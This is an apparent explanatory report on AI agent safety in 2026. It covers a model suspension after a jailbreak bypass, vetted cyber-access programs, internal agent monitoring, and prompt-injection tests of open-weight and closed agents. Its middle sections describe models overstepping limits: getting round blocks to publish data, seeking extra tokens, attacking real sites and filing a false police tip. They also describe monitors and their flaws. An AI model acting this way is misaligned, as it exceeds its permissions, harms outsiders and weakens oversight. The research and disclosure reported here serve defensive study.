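The safeguards did well in tests before the launch. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a program that pays people to find flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner tested single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in brief testing, and Anthropic thinks preventing jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

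The classifier Anthropic added in June blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how much more. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware) points out that the classifier doesn't change the model's abilities or address techniques not yet discovered.

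Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user might therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its safeguards stop it. That matters less if the help was never dangerous, as Anthropic maintains.

### Vetted access at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

False positives are a particular problem for security professionals. Many have met high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). All three companies now let approved defenders use models with fewer restrictions:

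| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red | Fairwind |
| What members get | Glasswing: Mythos models. Verification: Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards | Blue: general models with fewer cybersecurity safeguards. Red: models trained for security research | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and Gemini 4 Argon without cybersecurity guardrails |
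| Who can join | Glasswing: protectors of critical infrastructure and software. Verification: security teams | Approved individuals and organizations | Governments, infrastructure operators and other trusted organizations |
| Main conditions | Glasswing: strict security controls. Verification: legitimate security work | Identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations | Access only for security staff, with protections such as multi-factor authentication |

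OpenAI's two tiers work differently from Fable and Mythos. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the safeguards around the model. Removing them made almost no difference on this test because the model itself refused nearly everything. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and it completed 95.0%. Blue may still help a lot with more ordinary defensive work, which this test didn't cover.

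In November, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

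Google admits only organizations to Fairwind, which had more than 650 partners when Flynn (2026) announced it in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Members first received a small model built for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. On October 1, Google launched its much stronger Gemini 4 Argon and gave it to trusted defenders before anyone else (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

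Anthropic also shares the results of Mythos 5 without giving people direct access to the model. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to scan their code with it through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) adds that a person must approve every fix before anyone applies it. This rule is unusually strict for software changes, and Anthropic can enforce it because it controls the product.

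OpenAI was less strict about how its vetted customers run agents. In August, it required individual Daybreak members to adopt hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal. But it only "strongly" encouraged Codex users in the program to switch from full access to Auto-review, through changes to app defaults and other features, and it recommended sandboxes as a best practice. These customers had passed identity checks and accepted legal conditions, and OpenAI itself warned that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Mandatory supervision would have been easier to justify for them than for almost any other group, but the firm requirement only addressed account theft.

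### Was the suspension justified?

The best argument for the suspension comes from Anthropic's description of the model. The company had said that Mythos-class models could cause serious damage without safeguards, and it relied on those safeguards to justify releasing Fable 5. When officials learned that someone had bypassed them, they could reasonably worry that other bypasses would give users access to more dangerous abilities. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, argued that Anthropic had kept describing its product as a munition until a government believed it.

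Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the suspension did little to stop this work, because an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and used it instead.

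This is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

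The order's form is harder to defend than the idea of a pause. It barred people by nationality, but an American hacker could have used the bypass as well as a foreign one. It also covered Mythos 5, so vetted defenders lost a tool because of a flaw in the public version's safeguards. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out what to fix. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law. It warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

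Some observers suspected other motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over the company's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. An agreed scale would have given the government and Anthropic more definite criteria to argue over in June, but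 they could still have disagreed about the scores.

### What a recall can and cannot do

The suspension showed that a provider can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, people could have downloaded them for three days before the order arrived, and nobody could have remotely disabled those copies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the administration's requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to Politico, as cited by Bove. The worry in *Deployment Corrections* about losing customers to competitors had some basis. While Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, held the top score among accessible models on a test of multi-week tasks, according to Tom's Hardware.

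Providers sometimes hold back a model on their own initiative. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Axios reported that OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August after tests showed critical hacking abilities. Both decisions, like the government's order, were about cyberattacks.

For careless users, the June suspension was mostly an inconvenience. If the hobbyist's agent had been running on Fable 5 that Friday evening, it would have lost its model partway through the job. She could then have switched it to Opus 4.8 with the same access to her email, card and code, and with every confirmation prompt still off.

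Recalling a model would make more sense as a response to accidents if that model were unusually prone to them. The closest case came a few weeks later, when GPT-5.6 deleted files in Codex, and OpenAI kept offering the model while it fixed the harness.

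## How Anthropic and OpenAI run agents inside their own companies

In most of the reported July deletions, customers had switched Codex to full access. By then, OpenAI had barred its own staff from using that setting, and they have to run Codex in a sandbox. Anthropic also puts automatic checks on its employees' agents, but the company took months to discover or report some of what its models had done.

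Anthropic and OpenAI should find it much easier to supervise their own agents than their customers' agents. With a customer's agent, the provider may see only separate requests. Inside the company, it also controls the computers, can keep full records, and can ask the employee what she wanted. But internal use is riskier in one way, because staff test unreleased models, sometimes with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off.

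### OpenAI's rules for its own staff

OpenAI (2026) published its internal Codex settings on May 8 in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The settings allow Codex to run in read-only or workspace-write mode but not with full access, and users can't override this restriction. It applies to the desktop app, the command line and the editor extension.

Codex can freely reach the network destinations OpenAI expects it to need, can't reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's sample settings block pastebin.com, a site where anyone can publish text. Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox.

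| | OpenAI's staff | An individual customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Required | On by default, but she can remove it |
| Full access | Not allowed | Available from a menu or with a launch option |
| Network | Expected sites allowed, others blocked or subject to approval | Off by default, but she can turn it on |
| Requests to leave the sandbox | Auto-review | She answers them unless she turns on Auto-review |
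| Logs | The security team can investigate them | She has to check them herself |

The internal rules let common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. Employees may also be able to go back to answering approval requests themselves, because the sample settings put Auto-review in an ordinary configuration file rather than the one administrators enforce.

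OpenAI's logs include the employee's prompts, the approval decisions, the results of the agent's actions and any blocked connections. If security software flags something unusual on an employee's computer, another AI agent reads these logs to work out what the employee asked for and what Codex did, and the security team reviews that agent's analysis. The logs give OpenAI some of the context that a provider usually lacks with outside customers, such as whether the user requested a deletion that might otherwise look suspicious.

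A business can impose similar rules on its staff. The hobbyist could copy most of them, but she could also remove them whenever they got in her way. OpenAI has reasons to be stricter with employees, who work with its code and secrets. Some customers need full access because they run Codex inside their own containers, but that justifies an exception for containers more than it justifies offering full access on any laptop. OpenAI's engineers evidently get professional work done without full access, though they have a security team to maintain the list of approved sites.

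OpenAI also monitors its agents for problems that these settings don't prevent. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviewed each session after it ended, including the model's reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. This could catch repeated bad behavior, but it would have been far too late to save PocketOS's database.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer, layered system meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. It starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a human response. Outside testing has found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring too. In October, a pilot stress test by the AI safety research group METR uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR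 Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### Three actions that auto mode blocked at Anthropic

Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews risky actions, is the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. In August, Anthropic described three actions it had blocked there:

- Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next.
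- During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrator rights over the entire cloud account.

A network rule like OpenAI's would probably have stopped the report from getting out. It wouldn't have helped with the administrator rights, because setting up access was the task. Preventing that mistake required comparing the role Claude chose with the one the employee wanted, which a sandbox can't do.

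Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, so they don't show how often the classifier fails. The 17% miss rate from March is more informative, but it may be too low. The dangerous actions in that test were all ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier may be more likely to miss dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's incident log also includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The company described this case a month before PocketOS lost its database in much the same way, so Anthropic already knew about this kind of behavior.

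### The October disclosure and the false police tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published examples of Claude taking actions that nobody had intended during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
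- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company didn't name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

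One site's identity became public anyway. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled out a tip form there, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

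The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who found it only after Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to October 7, 81 days after the submission. That delay includes both the time Anthropic took to detect the tip and the time it took to report it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police said the company took months to inform them.

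This was reckless autonomous use by a provider. Anthropic meant no harm, but it let a model act on randomly chosen live websites with nothing to stop it from sending a form to the police. The spam filter, the kind of defense Narayanan and Kapoor favor, kept the tip from wasting an investigator's time.

According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The attempt to publish the internal report followed the same pattern. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

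### Full records, slow discovery

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

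The mistaken instructions don't fully explain this behavior. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that it had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan missed a separate batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a fourth incident later came to light, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's system in January 2026. Anthropic had the evidence in its records but didn't disclose the break-in until September.

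By then the search had grown to 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 10,000 would produce about 48,000 false alarms, along with the handful of transcripts that Anthropic was looking for. Other AI models can sort through the alarms, but they also make mistakes.

Anthropic has since built a real-time classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode is more lenient with customers, since a single block doesn't end the task and Claude can try a safer route. That is understandable, because ending a task over a false alarm would interrupt a test run at Anthropic but could lose a customer a night's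 work.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors lacked adequate screening.

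The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. The missing logs also concealed the failure. These were mostly conversations rather than agents carrying out tasks, but the gap is relevant because Anthropic failed to notice that an important safeguard was off on its own platforms.

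Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably didn't increase real-world risk, but that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

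A few contractors also exploited a flaw in the same platforms to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

| Problem | How long before Anthropic fixed or reported it |
|---|---|
| Classifiers off on the human-feedback platforms | 11 months before Anthropic fixed it |
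| Break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 | About eight months before public disclosure |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 81 days before Anthropic told the police |
| Contractors' unauthorized access | Several weeks before Anthropic closed it |

Anthropic's August risk report seems to include an even closer parallel to careless customers. thezvi's blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* has a section on "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

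METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as fairly light and based solely on the internal version of that report. The reviewers therefore assessed Anthropic's own account of its monitoring, not the records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

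### Supervising millions of outside customers

Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards for external use of its models than for internal use. For the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible, its *Risk Report* (2026) calls the safeguards "likely" to prevent most catastrophic harm from internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent most of it from external use. The report also argues that external use is less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment.

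Ordinary accidents would be even harder to detect. An attack on another company's website is recognizable as an attack, yet Anthropic needed months to find one in its own records. If the hobbyist's agent deletes the wrong folder, Anthropic may receive only a single routine-looking command, and it would have no way to ask her what she meant.

Internally, Anthropic and OpenAI have partly avoided the problem of detecting reckless use by limiting what agents can access. OpenAI bans all employees from using full access, so it doesn't have to detect which of them are using it carelessly. Anthropic cut off the live web for its evaluations, so it no longer has to catch every form a model might submit there.

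Providers could do something similar in their own harnesses, for example by allowing full access only inside a container. Claude Code already applies a limited rule of this kind to people who start bypass mode with full administrator rights. Some customers would switch to a less restrictive harness, but a container rule would protect those who stayed, and nobody would have to read their transcripts.

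Anthropic's defenders could reply that its disclosures and corrections are evidence of restraint. The Philadelphia police would probably never have noticed the tip if Anthropic hadn't told them. The company also raised its February estimate of its models' risk from "very low" to "low" after discovering the gap on its feedback platforms. The Next Web, which was quite critical of Anthropic, noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior, according to Fortune.

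This is a good reason to believe the companies take their own failures seriously, and a company that punished itself for every disclosure would soon stop looking for them. Some of the lessons also reach customers. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to the kinds of mistakes it had seen in its internal tests, then made auto mode the default. Hobbyists can still turn it off, though, while OpenAI's employees can't disable their sandbox.

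## The same agents on open-weight models

Someone who runs a downloaded model on her own computer has no administrator to lock her settings and no provider to run checks on its servers. She still has a harness, and most of its permission prompts and sandboxes work the same way with any model. In tests, open-weight models have usually been easier to hijack than closed ones. But in a large test of ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved, the one open-weight model did about as badly as the closed models.

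### Changing only the model

The hobbyist could keep her harness, settings and overnight routine and change only the model, as some OpenClaw users considered doing after Anthropic's April cut-off. Codex and Claude Code also let users change the model. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran both harnesses with GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, two Chinese open-weight models.

| Harness | What stays the same | What may disappear |
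|---|---|---|
| Codex | The sandbox and approval prompts | Auto-review by an OpenAI model |
| Claude Code | Manual approval, her own rules, the optional sandbox, the check on critical deletions, and bypass mode | Auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic's scan of what the agent reads |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw's own approval settings | Any filters the model's provider runs |

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* explains that the sandbox works on the user's machine, so Codex keeps its most important protection when it runs an open-weight model. The sandbox blocks a command to delete the user's photos no matter which model proposed it. Auto-review, however, needs a model to do the reviewing. On a computer that never contacts OpenAI, either the local model would have to review its own requests or the user would have to answer them.

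Claude Code loses more, because its auto mode works only with models that Anthropic supports. On cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, those are recent Claude models, and Anthropic says a session with any other model starts in manual mode. Anthropic doesn't describe what happens with another company's model, but the same rule would put the hobbyist in manual mode.

That is probably less safe than auto mode, though it looks stricter. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. The extra prompts may also lead her to switch to bypass mode, which needs no classifier and so doesn't depend on Anthropic's servers.

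OpenClaw changes the least, because it handles approvals itself whichever model it uses.

### The defaults of OpenCode, Kimi Code and Qwen Code

People who use open-weight models often choose other harnesses, such as OpenCode, Moonshot AI's Kimi Code or Alibaba's Qwen Code. Their defaults differ a lot.

OpenCode has the loosest default permissions. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, every agent starts with a rule that allows all actions. The main exception is that OpenCode asks before reading .env files, which often contain passwords and keys. That check applies to OpenCode's file-reading tool but not to shell commands that print the same file. OpenCode doesn't ask before running a shell command or editing files outside the project. Its planning agent can't edit most files directly, but the default rules let it run shell commands that can change them.

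A new user who never changes OpenCode's settings therefore has roughly the same protection as in Claude Code's bypass mode. If she knows she needs more, she can add a few lines of configuration, for example to require her approval before shell commands run and to block uploads to a shared repository.

Kimi Code is stricter when someone is at the keyboard. Moonshot AI's *Interaction and input* describes three modes:

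- **Always Ask**, the default, lets the agent read without asking but requires confirmation for everything else.
- **Ask When Needed**, formerly called YOLO, approves ordinary actions but still asks about sensitive files and dangerous commands such as forced deletions.
- **Never Ask** approves everything, including access to sensitive files.

Kimi Code becomes more permissive when nobody is at the keyboard. Moonshot AI's *kimi command* says that non-interactive runs use automatic permission by default. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI instead refuse actions that would normally need approval, so with default settings they can do very little when a developer starts them from a script, while Kimi Code can do nearly anything.

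Qwen Code's default mode asks before file edits and shell commands, according to Mintlify's *approval modes*, a copy of Qwen Code's documentation from April 2026. A later version added a mode much like Anthropic's. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* explains that the harness approves read-only tools and edits inside the project, and can have a model judge the remaining actions. So this kind of check isn't exclusive to closed providers, although its quality depends on the judging model.

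Qwen Code also makes it easy to turn off the checks. Its *Approval Mode* page recommends YOLO mode only for trusted automation in controlled environments, but users can switch to it mid-session by pressing Shift+Tab a few times. In Claude Code, the same shortcut reaches bypass mode only if the user enabled it at launch.

If the hobbyist's agent tried to delete her folder of old photos to free up disk space, these harnesses would respond as follows:

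| Harness | Default setting | Least careful setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | It runs the command | The default is already this permissive |
| Kimi Code | It asks her, unless she started the run from a script | Never Ask runs it |
| Qwen Code | It asks her | YOLO mode runs it |

The makers of the harnesses set these defaults, which have little to do with whether anyone can download the model. OpenCode applies the same rules to closed models, and OpenAI lets subscribers use their Codex plans with it. OpenAI could refuse requests from OpenCode, but it supplies its models even though the program asks users to approve almost nothing.

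### What disappears when the weights run at home

A closed provider has several powers over an agent that nobody has over a model running entirely on its user's computer:

| What disappears | What it could do about a careless agent |
|---|---|
| The account | Give the provider someone to warn |
| Logs held by a third party | Help a victim or investigator find out what the agent did |
| Server-side safeguards | Block a command before it reaches the user's computer |
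| Bans | Cut off someone whose agent keeps harming others |
| Forced updates | Replace a model that turns out to be easy to hijack |
| Recall | Withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 |

She also loses the provider's rate limits and spending caps. An agent stuck in a loop on the Claude API eventually reaches its monthly cap, but on her own computer the loop costs only electricity, so she has less reason to notice it or switch it off.

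The loss of logs probably matters most to people other than the operator. If a local agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, as MJ Rathbun did, the only full record of its work might be on its operator's computer, where the operator could delete it. GitHub would still have the agent's public activity, but not the instructions behind it.

A closed provider can force users to update by retiring an old model, but a downloaded model keeps any weakness that researchers have since found. Updates to the harness can still help. If OpenAI improves the Codex sandbox, someone who runs a local model in Codex gets the improvement when she installs the new version.

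The model also keeps its training, so on her laptop it will still refuse any requests its developer trained it to refuse, unless she uses one of several known methods to remove this behavior. Someone planning a crime has a reason to do that, while a merely careless user doesn't. But refusals wouldn't protect a careless user much anyway, because deleting files is a normal request.

Few people can run the best open-weight models at home. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used data-center chips to test GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that limited hardware restricts most local users to small models, which are typically weaker than closed ones.

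Many people therefore use an open-weight model through a hosting company, where they again need an account and may face logging, filters and bans. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can move to another, and no host can recall the published weights.

### How easily attackers hijack them

Hijacking tests measure how often prompt injection diverts an agent from an ordinary task. An unattended agent is especially exposed because nobody is there to notice the diversion.

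In its best-known comparison, published in September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading US models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

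TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' services. The results therefore apply to someone running DeepSeek locally, but they don't show what safeguards DeepSeek's hosted service might add. Results from other groups are useful because CAISI works for a government that promotes American AI, and its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that American AI dominates.

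CAISI's evaluations of Kimi help less with this question because neither reports how often attackers could hijack a Kimi agent working for an honest user. The first, from late 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking's capabilities and censorship. The second, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), matters for deliberate misuse. It found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent the model from attempting offensive hacking tasks, and that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of 10 attempts.

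By July 2026, at least one open-weight model had become much harder to hijack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of simulated agents that worked with email, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept searching for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to take longer to hijack than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models.

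This comparison mixes the effect of the model with that of the provider's safeguards. CAISI tested the US models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the safeguards their providers normally add. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without additional safeguards, as someone running them at home would use them. The result is a good guide to what each kind of user gets, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from training.

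To measure capabilities, CAISI also used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the providers' system-level safeguards disabled. Running the hijacking test on both models with and without these safeguards would show how much the safeguards contribute, and comparing GLM-5.2 with the versions that lack them would be a fairer test of the models themselves.

Closed models also did better in other tests. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B substantially less safe than the closed models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same harness. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against gpt-oss-120B 32.8% of the time. The comparison with GPT-5.2 keeps the developer constant, although GPT-5.2 is also newer.

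However, tests that use familiar attacks may overstate closed models' advantage. *Environment Steering* (2026) left out closed models because they consistently resisted every attack in its standard benchmarks. The models' transcripts suggested that they had learned from similar attacks during training, so a new attack may work better.

In a public competition, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including closed ones and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once, some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too. An attacker who hijacks a well-defended closed model may therefore be able to use the same attack on local agents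 with little extra work.

### How much the harness contributes

Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating the harness from the model, because they ran the same open-weight models in both Codex and Claude Code. They built 155 attacks around "skills", packages of instructions and files that people add to an agent for a particular kind of job. The user's request was always harmless, but the skill or its supporting files contained something malicious. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

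| Model | In Codex | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Not tested | 15.5% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 50.3% | 33.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (open-weight) | 33.5% | 34.2% |

In Claude Code, replacing Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.1 raised the attack success rate by 18 percentage points. Moving GLM-5.1 from Claude Code to Codex raised it by almost another 17 points. For GLM-5.1, the harness mattered nearly as much as the choice between an open and a closed model.

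The harness made almost no difference to how safely MiniMax-M2.7 behaved. The model was also safer in Codex than GPT-5.5, perhaps partly because it was less capable. It completed only 17.4% of its tasks there, compared with 42.6% for GPT-5.5, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the malicious step. GLM-5.1 in Claude Code was still safer than GPT-5.5 in Codex, so a closed model doesn't guarantee better protection.

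### Mistakes without an attacker

PocketOS lost its database to an agent's mistake, with no attacker involved. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found that of 72 publicly reported incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 also had no attacker.

They rebuilt 96 incidents as simulations, sometimes in more than one version. One simulated project, for example, had tests that wiped the live database, which an agent would trigger by checking its own work. They also built nearly identical versions without the hazard. Four closed models and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in the same harness, and a program checked whether they had caused harm:

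| Model | Harm with no attacker | Harm with untrusted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 29% | 28% |

The right-hand column mostly covers prompt injection, where DeepSeek did worst. For ordinary mistakes, DeepSeek falls within the range of the closed models. Across all the simulations, differences between the incidents, such as what the agent could access and what its task was, explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%.

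Worryingly, though, DeepSeek identified the hazard and went ahead anyway in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and a warning just before the harmful step didn't help much. GPT-5.6-luna never did this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 2 of 34 sessions. Gemini, also a closed model, did it in 15 of 49.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found a much larger gap in tests of agents that operate a computer. The instructions looked harmless, but following them would cause damage. When the danger was in the computer's environment, open-source models caused harm in more than 96% of cases on average, compared with 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The open-source models never explicitly refused. Wang and colleagues tested only one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so other models people run at home could easily be worse.

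Even in these tests, the provider's influence is hard to exclude completely, because closed models are available only through their providers. When Wang and colleagues later tried Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the 108 simulations, which they left out of the model's results. A downloaded model has no such filter, but blocking a simulation isn't necessarily useful, since the filter may have been reacting to harmless work.

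None of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each when a simulated user had to confirm actions and approved only those the task had asked for. Anthropic's tester study showed that real people are much less careful. Still, confirmation doesn't depend on a provider, so someone running DeepSeek at home can have the same protection if she reads the confirmation prompts.

### Are people who run open weights less careful?

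These tests measure models and harnesses, so they don't show whether people who run open-weight models skip confirmations more often than customers of closed providers do.

Usage data can't settle this. Anthropic knows how many Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode because it can collect data from its own product, but nobody has to collect the same data about a local model. OpenRouter counts the tokens that OpenClaw users send through it, but these go to hosted models, and the count doesn't show who approved the agents' actions. Download counts are even less informative. CAISI found that people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking in its first month only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1, but this doesn't show how many ran either model as an agent.

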